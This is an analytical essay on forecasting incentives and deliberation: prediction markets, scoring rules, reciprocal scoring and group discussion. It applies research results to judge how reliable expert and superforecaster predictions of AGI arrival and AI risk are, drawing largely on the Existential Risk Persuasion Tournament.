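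*Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008) compared real-money and play-money forecasts of 19 films' box-office takings and did not find the advantage seen elsewhere outside sports. The average error was 41% in the real-money Iowa Electronic Markets and 31% in the play-money Hollywood Stock Exchange, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). However, the Iowa markets admitted only people affiliated with a university, and in many of them all the traders were students using $5 or $10 from the organisers. Gruca and colleagues also tested whether play-money prices become more accurate as good traders accumulate wealth. They found no improvement across more than 500 films released between 1999 and 2002, perhaps because new and less knowledgeable players kept joining.

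Luckner (2007), in *Prediction Markets*, split 60 students into three groups of 20, and each group traded on the last 20 matches of the 2006 football World Cup. He paid each group under a different scheme, but average pay was €50 in all three.

| Payment | Matches in which the highest-priced outcome occurred | Correlation between prices and outcome frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed €50 | 7 of 20 | 0.34 |
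| In proportion to the final value of holdings | 4 of 20 | 0.19 |
| €500, €300 and €200 for the top three | 9 of 20 | 0.84 |

The group paid most directly for performance made the worst forecasts. Its prices for a match's three possible outcomes should have added up to 100, but on average they added up to only 53. Luckner thinks the students were afraid of losing money and would not pay what they thought a contract was worth. If so, the prices did not reflect their beliefs, and a forecaster who states a probability would not have the same problem. With only 20 matches and one market per group, a few surprising results could also have changed how the groups ranked.

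*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports a much larger experiment, run within the Good Judgment Project. Researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a poll, and compared their forecasts of 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll answers. But teams in the polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for systematic over- or underconfidence. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions. The researchers ranked participants in both formats, by earnings in the market and by Brier score in the polls, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of payment. It does show that forecasts can be accurate without the prospect of trading gains and losses, and that the method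 used to combine forecasts can change which format is more accurate.

In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) asked the same people to trade and to state their probabilities. Combining the stated probabilities with market prices was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, so the traders knew things that their trades did not reflect.

### Very large payments

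If payment works by making people try harder, a very large payment should have a visible effect. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus for accuracy, then two questions of another kind with a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for correct answers. The researchers chose the amount at random for each session. The larger bonus exceeded the students' median monthly income.

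One of the problems resembles forecasting. Suppose 1% of women at a certain age have breast cancer, and a test comes back positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who do not. A woman with a positive result has about a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most people give a far higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is. A forecaster makes the same kind of mistake if they find an argument for imminent AGI persuasive and forget how often such arguments have failed.

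Students offered the large bonus spent 39% longer on the questions. On abstractly worded problems like the cancer one, they were right about 8% of the time, compared with 11% for the small bonus, a difference that chance could easily explain. The only significant improvement was on trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong, where correct answers rose from 38% to 48%. The 68 economists and students whom Enke and colleagues had asked to predict the results expected performance to improve by about 25% from no bonus to the small one, and by another 25% from the small to the large.

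The comparison between no bonus and the small bonus is more relevant to unpaid surveys, but it is less reliable. Across five of the six tasks, people answered correctly 3.4 percentage points less often with no bonus than with the small one. Everyone answered the questions without a bonus first, so practice could explain some of the difference.

The researchers' explanation is that extra effort helps people resist a hasty answer but does not supply a method they lack. Someone who has never learned to combine a base rate with a test result will not work it out in a few more minutes, however large the bonus. XPT participants had months to read, consult others and learn the method, so effort could help them more than it could help people in the laboratory. But much of the disagreement over AI timelines is about which past trends to extrapolate and how far, and working harder within the wrong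 approach would not correct it.

### When people misunderstand the payment

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if people understand that honest reports earn the best expected reward. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) studied a version that pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that even people who dislike risk should report their true beliefs. When the researchers explained the incentives in full, more than 40% of reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most truthful when the researchers withheld the numerical details of the incentives.

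The published version, *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), adds that the false reports tended towards the middle of the scale. When participants chose directly among the possible payments, most did not pick the one that was best for them in theory. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found a similar result with another payment method, in which people say what known chance of a prize they would accept in exchange for a bet on the event. Explaining the method's incentives led to more false reports, and people spent no more time on the task. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson concluded that the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

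A bias towards the middle would inflate reports of very small probabilities, so that someone who believed 1% might report 5%. Superforecasters have had years of scored practice and are less likely to make this mistake than AI experts who are new to scoring rules. An organiser can reduce the risk by telling people that honest reports earn the most on average and showing the formula only to those who ask for it.

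### Prizes for the top few

Many contests pay only the best performers. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains why this rewards exaggeration. Suppose Ann and one rival compete for a prize that goes to the better score. Ann thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and knows her rival will report 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins if it does happen, which raises her estimated chance of the prize to 80%. Exaggerating in this way worsens her expected quadratic score by 0.0225.

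Prizes for top finishers can change what forecasters submit. The winner of a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning site, to predict college basketball results told the site's staff that he had modelled what his competitors would submit. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, all of whom won prizes.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest which picks its winner without any randomness can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Their remedy is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With two forecasters and scores of 1 − (q − o)², it works like this:

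Ann's chance of winning = ½ + ½ × (Ann's score − her rival's score)

If Ann honestly reports 80%, her chance of winning is 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it does not, or 50.5% overall by her own beliefs. Reporting 95% would lower her overall chance to 49.4%. However, a single lottery is close to a coin toss, so the worse forecaster often wins.

With many questions, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%. But this version guarantees that honest forecasts are the best strategy only if learning the answer to one question would not change anyone's forecast on another. Correlated questions, such as those about AI benchmarks, don't meet that condition.

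Exaggeration by individuals can improve the group's forecast, because a simple average tends to be too cautious and exaggeration can offset that. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which the average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. This might help explain why the top-three prizes did best in Luckner's experiment. The XPT used a proper scoring rule for its near-term bonuses, which removes the incentive to exaggerate as long as each person's payment depends on her own score and not on her rank.

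### What unpaid forecasters stand to gain

Unpaid forecasters may still care about being right. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues concluded that accurate markets need knowledgeable and motivated traders, and that money is only one way to get them. Bragging rights can be another. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for forecasting tournaments, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) counted on participants' wish to reduce such risks as well as on money and reputation. They thought payment undermines people's own interest in a task only under a narrow range of conditions. Rewards that honour an achievement may even strengthen that interest.

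This reply is much stronger for Cotra and Metaculus users, who have reputations to protect, than for the surveyed researchers, whose individual answers are averaged together. Payment should therefore improve accuracy more relative to the surveys than relative to Cotra or Metaculus. Reputation can also encourage bold forecasts, because a bold date attracts attention now, while the embarrassment of missing it may be decades away.

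Even there, the gain is probably small. Real money showed no benefit in the football markets, where participants were already keen, and a small bonus improved the Nairobi students' performance by at most a few percentage points. Neither experiment gave a panel months to research its probabilities and paid a random half of it for accuracy, so payment could still have a larger effect on people who would otherwise answer in a minute or two.

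Extra work must shift a well-calibrated forecaster's probability by about ten percentage points to improve her expected Brier score by 0.01. A survey respondent who had barely considered the question might move that far after being paid to read about it, so 0.01 is a reasonable guess at the gain on questions that resolve within a few years. A superforecaster who already reads about the subject for pleasure would probably gain less. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years later than those who gave years for fixed probabilities. Nothing in these experiments suggests that payment would move a median date that far.

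## Paying for forecasts that cannot be checked for decades

Suppose an organiser promises in 2022 to pay forecasters in 2060 according to whether AGI exists by then. Someone who discounts future money at 5% a year values $1,000 due in 38 years at about $157. The $10 that a forecaster expects to lose under the quadratic rule by reporting 10% when she believes 20% would matter to her only as much as $1.57 does today. The organiser could offset this by investing the stake, but a forecaster who was 50 in 2022 would be 88 at payout, and she would have to trust that somebody would still be running the scheme.

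The money may also be worth less in some of the futures she is forecasting. Nobody can collect a prize for predicting human extinction, as Astral Codex Ten points out. An AGI that made everyone rich would cause a milder version of the same problem, because an extra $1,000 would hardly matter. Suppose a forecaster believes AGI has probability p, and a dollar is worth w times as much to her if AGI arrives as it is if AGI does not. Under the quadratic rule, her best report is:

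q = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

Paying forecasters based on the outcome could make AGI look further away than they think it is. If a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by a given date, and a dollar would be worth a fifth as much to her if it arrived, she does best by reporting 17%. If money would then be worth nothing, she does best by reporting zero whatever she believes.

### How reciprocal scoring works

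Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying people for matching other forecasters rather than the eventual outcome. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into two teams that do not communicate. Each person submits a forecast, and her payment depends on the squared distance between it and the other team's median, so the organiser can pay her within days.

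Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might reward accuracy. People who cannot communicate tend to choose the answer they expect the others to choose, known as a Schelling point. If they all expect one another to aim for accuracy, that will be the most accurate answer.

Forecasters rewarded for matching each other could also settle on a poorly researched answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The lazy answer is zero, a quick web search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If they all say zero, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone, and the same is true if they all say 100 million or 500 million.

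Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by assuming that Anna always does the serious work and that Bob and Charlie know somebody in the group does. They also assume that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone who does the work expects others who do it to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modelling too. The last assumption is doubtful for AGI, given the fourteen-year gap between the forecasts of the XPT's two groups.

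In the paper's formal model, forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake. Each one spends effort to obtain an estimate of the true value, and more effort makes the estimate more precise. If α is the weight she puts on being close to the truth and π is the size of the reward for being close to the average forecast, her best forecast is:

f = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the average forecast) / (α + π)

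In the model, everyone's estimate is independent and unbiased, and nobody has any other information. Under these assumptions, a forecaster's best guess at the average forecast is also her best guess at the truth, so she reports what she believes. A larger prize makes her work harder, because a more precise estimate brings her closer to both the average and the truth.

### What the XPT paid for after 2030

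The model's conclusion fails when a forecaster thinks her peers are wrong. Suppose she believes AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2060 but expects her peers' median to be 20%. She can give only one number, and the organiser pays $1,000 × (1 − (her number − the median)²). She then expects to earn $160 less by reporting 60% than by reporting 20%. If she cares only about money, she will report 20%. If she gives equal weight to the truth and the money, she will report 40%, and if the money matters four times as much, 28%. A reader who sees only her answer cannot tell that she believes 60%.

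As Hadshar describes, the XPT's organisers avoided this problem by asking each person for their own forecast and, separately, for a prediction of other people's forecasts, and scoring only the prediction. Karger and colleagues had called this pairing "shadowing" in their 2022 plan for forecasting tournaments.

In the XPT, the forecaster in the example could give 60% as her own forecast and 20% as her prediction, with no reason to misstate either. But she would earn the same if her own forecast were 5% or 95%. Calling the tournament's timelines for 2050 and 2100 incentivised is therefore misleading unless the reader knows what the incentive was for.

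The payment could still have improved people's own forecasts indirectly. To predict what careful people will conclude about AGI, a participant may have to read much of the same evidence and think it through. But if she already knows that superforecasters tend to be sceptical about AI, she can predict a low probability without reading any of it.

Astral Codex Ten instead defends the tournament as mostly a way of asking people with good forecasting records for their honest impressions. It argues that such people can be trustworthy when they have no incentive to misreport what they think. This is a reasonable argument for recruiting superforecasters, but it would apply equally to an unpaid survey of them.

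### How reciprocal scoring did in experiments

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on questions whose answers they would soon know. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after removing those who had rushed, failed attention checks or given impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, the weather, share prices and oil prices. For each, they gave a best estimate and four other points describing their uncertainty.

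The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes for the forecasts closest to what happened. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people won $100 by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions separately, with prizes for accuracy. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower is better.

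| Group | People | Error of best estimates | Error of all five points | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (control) | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Prizes for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On best estimates, the reciprocal group did as well as the group competing on outcomes and significantly better than the control group. On all five points, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the outcome group (p = 0.03) but still better than the control group. Because all three groups had the same prize money, the experiment is also a randomised test of rewarding accuracy. Rewarding accuracy improved best estimates by just under a fifth of a standard deviation, a small but real effect for people spending about four minutes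 on each question.

The result is harder to apply to AGI. Every question resolved within four weeks, and participants could look up recent figures. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on outcomes, so anyone trying to match their answers had good reason to expect those answers to be close to the truth. When people predict one another's forecasts for 2060, nobody's payment depends on what happens.

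For their second study, in August 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters. The teams spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19, first with no change in policy and then under 13 possible interventions, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. Each forecaster's bonus depended on matching the other team's median. Although the teams did not communicate, they ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021.

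They agreed, but they underestimated deaths in both years. The combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the country reported just under 379,000. The forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died that year by late September. There is no comparable record for checking the policy estimates. Later research supported the forecasters' low opinion of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the most effective single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the orders in those studies were looser than the one the forecasters were asked about.

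Nineteen of the forecasters also completed an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. These forecasters gave a single number, so some of the distortion in the 60% example happens in practice, though it seems to have been mild among people who largely agreed.

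### The herding objection

Paying people to match one another could make them repeat the conventional view. The formal model leaves this out because it assumes that forecasters share no information. Suppose instead that they have all read the same published timeline and that each also has some evidence of her own. A forecaster aiming only at the truth gives her own evidence a weight of k and the published timeline the rest. If a share r of her reward depends on matching people who reason the same way, the weight on her own evidence falls to:

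k(1 − r) / (1 − kr)

With k at one half and r at 0.8, the weight drops from a half to a sixth. She relies on the published timeline because she knows everyone else has read it, even though she thinks it deserves only half the weight. The XPT's teams had read Metaculus's dates and Cotra's model, so their predictions of one another could easily have moved towards the earlier estimates. Their own forecasts were free of this financial pressure only because the organisers did not pay for them.

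Karger and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. A forecaster who expects her peers to be biased will move her answer towards theirs, but they argue that she has little reason to expect bias in people with strong forecasting records. But the XPT's experts had no such records, and the two groups disagreed so much that most participants must have thought one group was badly wrong.

A forecaster may also ignore useful evidence, such as an article in a language few people read, because she doubts that the other team has seen it. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Only 12 to 15 experts answered the XPT's question about Bostrom, and a group of 12 would have a 28% chance of missing the article.

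Karger and colleagues recommend discouraging laziness and collusion by requiring visible contributions to team discussions, having outsiders judge the rationales and keeping team membership anonymous. Scoring people against several teams also makes it harder for two friends to agree on an answer. In the 2021 experiment, people trying to match superforecasters spent about as long on the questions as people trying to match outcomes, so laziness was not a problem.

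Herding can also be useful. Most people would improve their forecasts by moving towards those of a more skilled group, which may be why the reciprocal group did well. Herding does harm when a minority has better evidence than the majority. This may be true of advanced AI, since few people follow the research closely, but those who do could be either better informed or too enthusiastic.

### Who predicted the others best

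Superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than experts in the XPT. Hadshar reports that, within both groups, people with higher scores gave lower estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk. The table compares the median forecasts of the top-scoring fifth with those of each whole group. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000.

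| Forecast for 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters | All AI experts | Top fifth of AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
| People answering | 88 | 16 | 29–30 | 5 |

If good reciprocal scores indicate good long-range judgement, the high scorers' forecasts deserve more weight. Hadshar considers this link plausible but warns that the method is too new for anyone to know. The figures concern AI risk, not the date of AGI, though she says superforecasters tended to be more sceptical of fast progress too.

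She also offers a less flattering explanation for the superforecasters' scores. They were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may have known what their friends would say.

People tend to assume that others think as they do, which could produce the link between high scores and low risk estimates. Someone whose estimate is close to the median will predict the median well, whether or not it is right. Karger and colleagues report in their 2025 paper on the tournament that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. That error would lower their reciprocal scores even if they were right about AI.

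Those proponents gave particularly extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. Karger and colleagues think people may look harder for evidence that confirms their views when the result is less likely to embarrass them. If so, expecting a forecast to be checked against the outcome restrains forecasters in a way that the XPT's reciprocal payments did not. But a person who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive after 2030 would make the same pattern of forecasts.

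Although the superforecasters had higher scores, their near-term forecasts were about as accurate overall as the domain experts' on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### Two other ways to pay

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards people for their own answers and for predicting other people's. People earn more for an answer that is more common than the panel predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel say AGI will arrive by 2060, but the panelists predicted that only 20% would. For their answers, those who said yes score ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and those who said no score ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13.

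The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who expects AGI by 2060 will then tend to think the rest of the panel underestimates how common her view is, so she expects to earn the most by stating it. A forecaster who puts the chance at 60% could therefore say yes even though she expects most of her peers to say no.

Karger and colleagues (2021) cite an experiment by Frank and colleagues in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. Prelec's proof assumes a large panel whose members start from the same assumptions about how common each opinion is, and the five AI experts who answered the Bostrom question do not fit that description. The method also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so a panel that shares a mistaken view can earn as much as one that is right. Explaining simpler payment schemes has led people to misreport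 their beliefs, so few participants are likely to work out why honesty pays under this one.

An organiser can instead pay for forecasts of early signs, which should be possible to check within a few years. In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues recommend questions that correlate strongly with the distant outcome but only weakly with each other, so that each adds new information. Their example uses three early signs that experts nominated in 2015 for a scenario in which AI causes major disruption to white-collar work by about 2040. Payment then depends on real events, but someone still has to judge how closely those events are connected to the distant outcome.

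Early signs of which long-range forecasts are right may be hard to find. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI's risk to humanity. One side put the risk at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change each other's minds. The participants expected the answer to the best question to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

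### LEAP's question about 2030

LEAP, the institute's recurring survey, had a different problem with a question about its own panelists' future opinions. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves difficult scientific problems. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened.

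The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. When the institute published the results in November 2025, it reported this figure as the average expert's probability of rapid progress. Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain she will win.

Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it does not, she expects 20% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. The share she should expect on average is:

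0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The institute scored answers by squared error, so 36% would be her best answer. If another panelist had the same view of her colleagues but answered 23%, she would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. A third could answer 23% because she was sure the panel would split that way.

One superforecaster said he had misread the question and given his own probability. Critics thought many other respondents had probably done the same, since the scenarios ran to more than three pages and didn't end with a reminder of what to predict. If so, the average mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can convert it back into a probability.

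In early December, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but the institute can still count votes and reward accurate predictions. Karger also argued that the panel's collective view is useful even when an individual's is not. A panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict fairly how his colleagues will vote. He added that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence and did not depend on this question.

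His critics replied that a single number mixes a panelist's view of AI with her view of the panel. She might answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress is 50% likely, or because she thinks the panel will vote at random. They suggested asking panelists first for their own probability of each scenario, then for the chance that each would win the most votes, and finally for the share of the panel that would recognise each scenario if it happened. The institute could score the predictions about votes, but, as in the XPT, panelists would not be paid for their own probabilities.

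## Whether written rationales and longer deliberation improve forecasts

The XPT's organisers did not pay participants for their own forecasts beyond 2030, but asked them to explain those forecasts and discuss them for months. Participants in such a tournament write down their reasons, have to defend them, read other people's, and spend more time on the question than survey respondents would. These activities can affect accuracy differently, and most experiments change several at once.

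### Writing reasons down

A forecaster who writes a rationale may find that she has no reason for a belief, or remember evidence against it. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer two-choice general-knowledge questions and rate their confidence. Participants' confidence became more realistic when they wrote a reason why their answer might be wrong, but not when they wrote a reason in its favour. Asking forecasters only for "your reasons" may therefore produce a defence of the forecast without making it more accurate.

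Explaining a judgement can also make it worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam. Wilson and Schooler think people list the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then change their opinion to fit the list.

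Analysing reasons can also make predictions less accurate. In *Effects of Reasons Analysis on the Accuracy of Predicting Basketball Games*, Halberstadt and Levine (1999) found that self-described basketball experts who analysed the reasons for their predictions picked fewer winners than those who did not. These experts had watched many games, so their intuitions were worth something. Nobody has watched AGI arrive, so writing a rationale is less likely to displace a good intuition about its date. But writing still favours reasons that are easy to put into words, such as "scaling laws may hold", over a vague sense that projects take longer than people expect.

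Accurate forecasters write differently from others. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, used software to analyse the language of rationales from several tournaments. The best forecasters more often weighed opposing considerations, compared the event with similar past cases, and wrote about the past. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, also made people's rationales more like those of superforecasters. But the rationales may reflect how these people already think, in which case asking others to write rationales would not make them as accurate.

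### Having to answer for a forecast

A forecaster who expects questions has a reason to check her facts, but also to choose a forecast that is easy to defend. Lerner and Tetlock concluded in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they do not know. People who have already committed themselves to an opinion tend to look for arguments to defend it.

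XPT participants knew from the start that they would join teams, but many of the AI experts must have held views on the subject for years. They had also forecast alone before meeting their teams.

Accuracy also depends on what forecasters are held accountable for. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month tournament to be accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts, the quality of their reasoning, both, or neither. Those held accountable were more accurate than those who were not. Accountability for accuracy helped more than accountability for reasoning, and the gap grew during the tournament. However, people accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which made those who read it more accurate.

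The XPT could not hold participants accountable for the accuracy of forecasts about 2060, but it did reward their reasoning. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and that the organisers paid cash prizes to those who did well. On the distant AI questions, participants were therefore accountable only for their reasoning, the weaker of the two kinds of accountability. The votes also depended on what teammates found convincing. In a team that mostly thinks AGI is far off, a sound argument for 2035 might win fewer votes than a familiar one for 2080.

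### Reading other people's reasons

Forecasters who read each other's rationales can learn whether they relied on the same evidence, which they can't tell from the probabilities alone. Suppose two people start at 50% and each moves to 60% after reading some evidence. If their evidence is independent, someone who knows both sets should move to about 69%, because each set multiplies the odds by 1.5 and together they multiply them by 2.25. If both read the same article, the right estimate is still 60%.

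The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, lets people share this information without a meeting. They give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and sometimes its reasons, and then revise. Anonymity is supposed to stop them deferring to whoever is most senior or talks the most. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two.

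Many of those studies gave people only statistics about the group's answers. Rowe and Wright tested the effect of reasons separately in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (1996). Some people saw the group's median, some saw other members' reasons, and some answered again with no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. This is the best evidence that sharing rationales itself helps, though it comes from short-range questions.

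The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone, to forecast alone while seeing others' forecasts, or to forecast in teams that discussed their reasons online. It also randomly assigned some volunteers to receive training in probability. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that teamwork and training both improved accuracy. According to Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015), teams were 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years.

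For someone with an average Brier score of 0.20, a 23% improvement is 0.046, several times the 0.01 improvement that payment might plausibly produce. But teammates shared news, links and probabilities as well as reasons, and could see how their team ranked. They also learned the outcomes of their questions within months and could use them to judge which teammates to listen to, feedback that an XPT team discussing 2060 did not have.

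Discussion can also push a group in the wrong direction. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together small groups of residents from a liberal Colorado city and a conservative one to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. In nearly every group, all the members came from the same city. After talking, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their private answers, and members of each group disagreed with each other less. The XPT's mixed teams should have prevented this, but one participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn.

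### Spending more time

More time lets a forecaster find relevant facts, correct mistakes and react to news. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 Good Judgment Project forecasters and found that the best of them deliberated longer and updated their forecasts more often. The researchers did not assign deliberation times, so enthusiasm or ability could explain the result. Updating also helps partly because forecasters can respond to news, and XPT forecasters could no longer revise their forecasts once the tournament closed.

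The XPT lasted months, but participants did not give each question much attention. They had to answer the questions about existential risks and a random subset of the others, and most did not answer everything. Karger now thinks the organisers should have asked fewer questions. Another participant, commenting on the announcement, said that everything took longer than expected, which wore down their motivation, and that many of the notes they had to read seemed hastily written.

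### What deliberation did to the XPT's timelines

Hadshar reports how the spread of individual forecasts, measured by the standard deviation, changed over the tournament:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | Down 38% | Up 35% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Down 42% | Up 207% |

The superforecasters came to agree with each other more, while the AI experts came to agree less. But the experts' figures come from only nine people on the first question and five on the second. If five experts gave probabilities of 40%, 45%, 46%, 50% and 55%, and the first expert then dropped to 11%, the standard deviation would triple while the median stayed at 46%. One expert changing their mind or dropping out could therefore have produced the 207% increase.

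The superforecasters' agreement is better established, but it does not show that they became more accurate. The average squared error of a group's members equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their forecasts. If their dates have a standard deviation of 20 years and a mean that is 15 years too late, their typical (root-mean-square) error is 25 years. Cutting the standard deviation by 38% reduces that error to about 19 years, because the people with the most extreme dates have moved closer to the mean. The mean is still 15 years too late, so the group's average forecast is no more accurate than before.

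Karger says that experts and superforecasters largely failed to persuade each other. He recalls an expert who based a forecast on Toby Ord's book and a superforecaster who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, after which the conversation made no progress. In other threads, people revised their forecasts after a teammate pointed out a fact they had missed.

The largest change Karger reports is on AI risk. The AI experts' median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger warns against drawing strong conclusions from this. The change is statistically significant if the forecasts are treated as independent, but teammates' forecasts were not. News during those months may also have reassured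 the experts. The superforecasters moved away from the experts' figure, so it is very unlikely that they were compromising.

Karger and colleagues (2025) say this stubbornness would be puzzling if participants had been Bayesian agents, who revise their probabilities in proportion to the evidence. It is less puzzling if, as they believe, people look harder for confirming evidence when they don't risk being embarrassed by an outcome soon.

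Another, more charitable explanation is that both groups already knew each other's arguments. Even ideal Bayesians converge only if they get evidence that both sides regard as informative. Superforecasters who had already heard the main arguments for early AGI would have had no reason to change their forecasts on hearing them again, and neither would experts who knew the standard objections. The published forecasts don't show whether people ignored good arguments or had already taken them into account.

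More time did not help much. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people to argue about AI risk for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it. The worried group's final estimate of the risk was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, neither far from where they had started. Karger thinks the two sides understood each other's arguments by the end, and he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

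The discussions clarified what the two groups disagreed about, although they did not demonstrably improve either group's forecasts. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. For a wider set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

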